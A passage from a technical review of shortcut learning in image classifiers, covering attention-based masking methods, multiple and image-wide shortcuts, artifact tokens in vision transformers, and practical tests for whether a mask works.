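rescaled so that the weights add up to one. The network learns α, which starts at 1. In the earlier example of three tokens with softmax weights of 87%, 12% and 2%, the reversed weights are 2%, 12% and 87%. After the subtraction, practically all the weight is on the first token.

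On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 81.6% to 83.8% in one small vision transformer and from 81.5% to 83.5% in another. An object detector with ordinary attention lost 0.7 points of average precision on objects against unusual backgrounds such as glaciers, while the version with inhibition lost none. These modest gains show that a network can learn to rely less on backgrounds when training strengthens what it attends to most.

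Van der Wal and colleagues used object outlines for about 12,500 ImageNet photographs to measure how much attention fell on the object. Among the most attended points, the object's share was roughly three quarters with inhibition and more than 25 percentage points lower without it. In the ordinary transformer, the most attended tokens were frequently outside the object, which is closer to what DropTop assumes. The new attention rule applies throughout training and can change which tokens become strong, so the higher share with inhibition doesn't show that the object was strongest to begin with. Attention between tokens is also a different quantity from activation.

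Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues argue that hiding a core feature does little harm. If a network recognises cows by the head, masking the head makes it learn skin texture, and the final network can use both. The two-feature classifier supports this for masks applied after training. If the shape has size 3 and the background size 1, ordinary training gives a score of 4.0 on an image with the opposite background. Fine-tuning for equally long with the shape hidden lowers the score to 1.8, which is still correct. Hiding the shape from the start lowers it to −2.6, which misclassifies the image. So masking a core feature by mistake is more dangerous in methods such as DropTop, which mask while the features are still forming.

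Their evidence from full ImageNet is less clear. Accuracy rose from 44% to 82% on "crane", from 49% to 69% on skunks and from 48% to 64% on coffeepots. Average accuracy fell slightly, so other classes must have lost at least as much in total, but Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues don't list them. ImageNet also has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine.

### Several shortcuts at once

Even when the mask does find a shortcut, the network may switch to another one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* found that methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on another, both on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, a dataset built for this test. Each UrbanCars image has labels for the type of car and for two possible shortcuts, the background and a second object that appears with the car. The training set has 4,000 images for each of the two car types, so any imbalance comes from the shortcuts.

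Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives an explanation that doesn't require the second shortcut to grow. Alavi analyzes linear classifiers trained on images edited so that a chosen cue, then called "covered", no longer predicts the label. With unlimited data and logistic loss, each uncovered cue adds its log-odds to the score when it agrees with the label and subtracts them when it misleads.

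For example, suppose the odds that a cue agrees with the label are 16 to 1 for the object's shape, 32 to 1 for the background and 4 to 1 for a watermark. Each cue contributes the base-2 logarithm of its odds to the score, so the contributions are 4, 5 and 2. The table gives the score for the correct class when the shape is intact.

| Covered cue | Only the background misleads | Only the watermark misleads | Both mislead |
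|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7 | −3 |
| Watermark | −1 | 9 | −1 |
| Background | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Covering the watermark makes the classifier fail on images with a misleading background that it used to get right, because the watermark no longer helps the shape outweigh the background's contribution of 5. The worst score still improves, from −3 to −1, and in Alavi's model covering more cues can never make it worse. Covering only the background makes every score positive, because the shape outweighs the watermark. A method therefore doesn't have to find every shortcut, as long as it finds the largest ones.

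Alavi tested this with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, using bird photographs with a matching background in 95% of training images and a matching watermark in 90%. When training covered the background, accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. When training covered the watermark, accuracy on images where only the background was misleading fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered, 85.8% with the watermark covered, and 98.2% with both covered.

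Side effects were much larger when the object was hard to recognise. In a cat-and-dog test with eight planted shortcuts, covering four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only some of the other four were misleading.

These experiments replaced cues in every training image, while a typical mask hides only part of a cue. When Alavi's simulations edited half of the images, covered cues kept some weight and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Masks such as DropTop's probably have milder side effects for the same reason, but they remove less of the shortcut.

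One remedy is to mask repeatedly, which worked in the MaskTune experiment with two coloured patches. A third round of accumulated masks raised accuracy from 97.0% to 98.9% on the biased digits and from 98.6% to 99.0% on ordinary digits. This is encouraging, but the patches were small and separate from each other. *MiMu* (2025) reports that its token-level method handles combinations of shortcuts less well, and suggests that this is because one transformer token may contain information from several shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* proposes a different remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, which addresses several shortcuts together.

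*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) argues that the problem arises mainly when people identify the shortcuts or obtain the masks, not when the network trains with them. Alavi's results agree, since covering both cues avoided the problem. But this is little help to the methods discussed here, which are meant for cases where nobody has identified the shortcuts.

### Cues that cover the whole image

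Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues describe a case in which MaskTune may not work at all. Some cameras and medical devices add a barely visible colour to every pixel. If one hospital has most of the patients with a disease, its scanner's tint predicts the diagnosis. Later work, such as *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), studies camera traces in their own right.

Hiding positions fails here because a network can still estimate the tint from the positions that remain. Suppose the tint shifts every position by the same small amount, and other differences between positions act as independent noise. If the network averages over n positions, the error in its estimate of the shift is proportional to 1/√n. Hiding 5% of positions therefore increases the error by less than 3%, hiding a third increases it by 22%, and hiding half increases it by 41%.

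Masking may even increase reliance on the shortcut when the shortcut is a uniform tint. The tint raises activations equally at all positions, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The top-ranked positions therefore stand out for other reasons, and many of them may be on the object. Hiding them makes the object harder to recognise, while the tint stays almost as easy to detect.

Park and colleagues provide some evidence that making a cue harder to see is not enough. They blended a texture into every CIFAR-10 photograph and trained simple classifiers on features from seven fixed image representations. The table shows accuracy when the texture pointed to the wrong class, along with results from a similar test that used textured handwritten digits and ten representations.

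| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Texture matches the class only by chance | 56.9% | 58.9% |
| Texture always matches | 11.4% | 0.5% |
| Texture always matches, images degraded | 5.6% | 3.8% |

Degrading the images helped slightly on digits and hurt on CIFAR-10. Both results were far below those for a texture that didn't predict the label. Degradation also affects the object, so this isn't a direct test of masking, but it suggests that changing the cue at random works better than hiding part of it. Alavi's cat and dog images had four shortcuts, including a colour tint, and randomising all four raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 70.9%. However, someone has to suspect the tint before they can randomise it.

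Channel masks may not help either, given RSC's results on Coloured MNIST. Kim and colleagues also used coloured digits to show that shortcuts harm continual learning. A network trained on them learned the next two digits more slowly and forgot the first two faster than one trained on plain digits. They used experience replay without DropTop, so the experiment doesn't test whether a mask on positions can prevent this harm.

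### Artifact tokens in transformers

Large vision transformers often have a few tokens with extremely high activations, which attract much of the attention from the other tokens. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, found about two or three of these "massive" tokens per image in two widely used pretrained models, CLIP and DINOv2. They seem mainly to regulate how attention flows through the network. If so, a high activation in one of these tokens is weak evidence about the image patch at that position.

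This could be a serious problem for small masks. In a ViT-B/16, two massive tokens could use up the whole targeted part of DropTop's mask at the start of training, and the rest of the mask would hide random patches. DropTop's ranking reduces this risk somewhat, because a token also needs similar values in the first and last layers to get a high fused score. Lu and colleagues also studied models that were larger than a ViT-B/16 and trained differently, so the problem may be less common in DropTop's networks.

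When Lu and colleagues masked the massive tokens in the middle layers, other tokens took over their role in a roughly fixed order. Masking during training could therefore move the artifact from one patch to another without making the network use different evidence about the object.

DropTop improved both transformer methods on which Kim and colleagues tested it. But they compared it with random dropping only on the five methods that use a ResNet-18, so the transformer gains could come partly from regularisation. A sensible precaution is to exclude massive tokens before ranking the rest. Lu and colleagues identify these tokens by comparing attention weights at a chosen layer, counting a patch token as an attention sink if the class token attends to it more than to itself.

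### Shortcuts spread across layers

A mask also has to act somewhere in the network, but Tsoy and Konstantinov found no single block that accounted for the whole effect of a shortcut. They measured each block's share in two ways. For "encoding", they trained one block on clean images and the rest on images with the shortcut, and recorded how far the error fell. For "forgetting", they trained one block on images with the shortcut and the rest on clean images, and recorded how far the error rose.

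In the main CIFAR-10 test, the encoding shares mostly added up to more than 100%, and the forgetting shares to less. The high encoding total makes sense if several blocks have to work together to use a shortcut. If two blocks were both essential, cleaning either one would remove the whole error, so their shares would add up to 200%. The low forgetting total suggests that one damaged block does limited harm while the others still represent the object well.

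Masking a shortcut at one point in the network may weaken it even if other layers also encode it. Recovering the core features is probably harder, because the damage builds up across the network. These are inferences from experiments that didn't include masks.

They also found that the frequency of the shortcut in the data and the choice of optimiser explained 62% of the variation in where fine-tuned networks forgot core features. A layer chosen for one training set may therefore be a poor choice if the data or training settings change. DomainDrop avoids the choice by masking a random layer at each training step. If the layer has to be fixed, comparing two or three candidates is safer than copying one from another network.

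### Testing a mask on new data

Each of these failures leaves signs that a practitioner can look for, although most of the tests need some images with extra annotations.

| Possible failure | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The object is strongest | Compare the hidden positions with object outlines | The mask falls on the object more often than its share of the image would predict |
| Several shortcuts | Measure accuracy for every combination of misleading cues | One group gets worse while the worst group improves |
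| Image-wide cue | Change the colour or texture of whole test images | Masking doesn't reduce the loss of accuracy |
| Artifact tokens | Remove the top-ranked tokens from a trained network | The predictions barely change |
| Unsuitable layer | Compare targeted and random masks at each candidate layer | Targeted masks are no better than random ones |

Comparing the hidden positions with object outlines must account for the object's size. If the object fills 30% of the picture and 30% of the hidden positions fall on it, the mask is no better than chance at finding the background. If only 10% fall on it, the mask hides background more often than chance, though the network may not be using that background. Overlap with the whole object also can't show whether the mask hides local cues, which would require outlines of parts such as legs and heads.

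Changing the image and measuring the response is a better way to find out what the network uses than relying on a saliency map. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* notes that these maps can fail basic sanity checks and change under small perturbations of the image. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) removes one token at a time and records how much the network's confidence in the correct class falls. It then divides the average fall for tokens outside the object's bounding box by the average for tokens inside it. A ratio above 1 means that removing a token outside the box lowers confidence more, on average, than removing one inside it.

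This ratio can miss reliance on a large background. Suppose removing any one of 160 outside tokens lowers the confidence by 0.002, and removing any one of 36 inside tokens lowers it by 0.006. The ratio is only 0.33, but the total drop is 0.32 outside and 0.22 inside. Removing a single patch of sky may also have almost no effect because the neighbouring patches show the same thing. Kang and colleagues also compare the largest drop outside with the largest inside, which is better at finding small cues such as watermarks. For a large background, replacing all of it at once makes more sense.

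Tests of this kind can also miss redundant shortcuts. In Alavi's experiment with eight shortcuts, changing one cue rarely changed the predicted class, because the other seven outweighed it. Counting changed predictions revealed no shortcuts in three of five runs, whereas measuring changes in the output score revealed all eight. Practitioners should therefore record scores as well as accuracy, and include images in which several cues are misleading at once.

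Cue-removed tests have a similar limitation. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that they mainly confirm that a network avoids known shortcuts. A network can pass a test with the background removed by relying on a scanner tint present in both the training and test images. Images from a different camera or hospital would expose this, even if nobody had thought of the tint.
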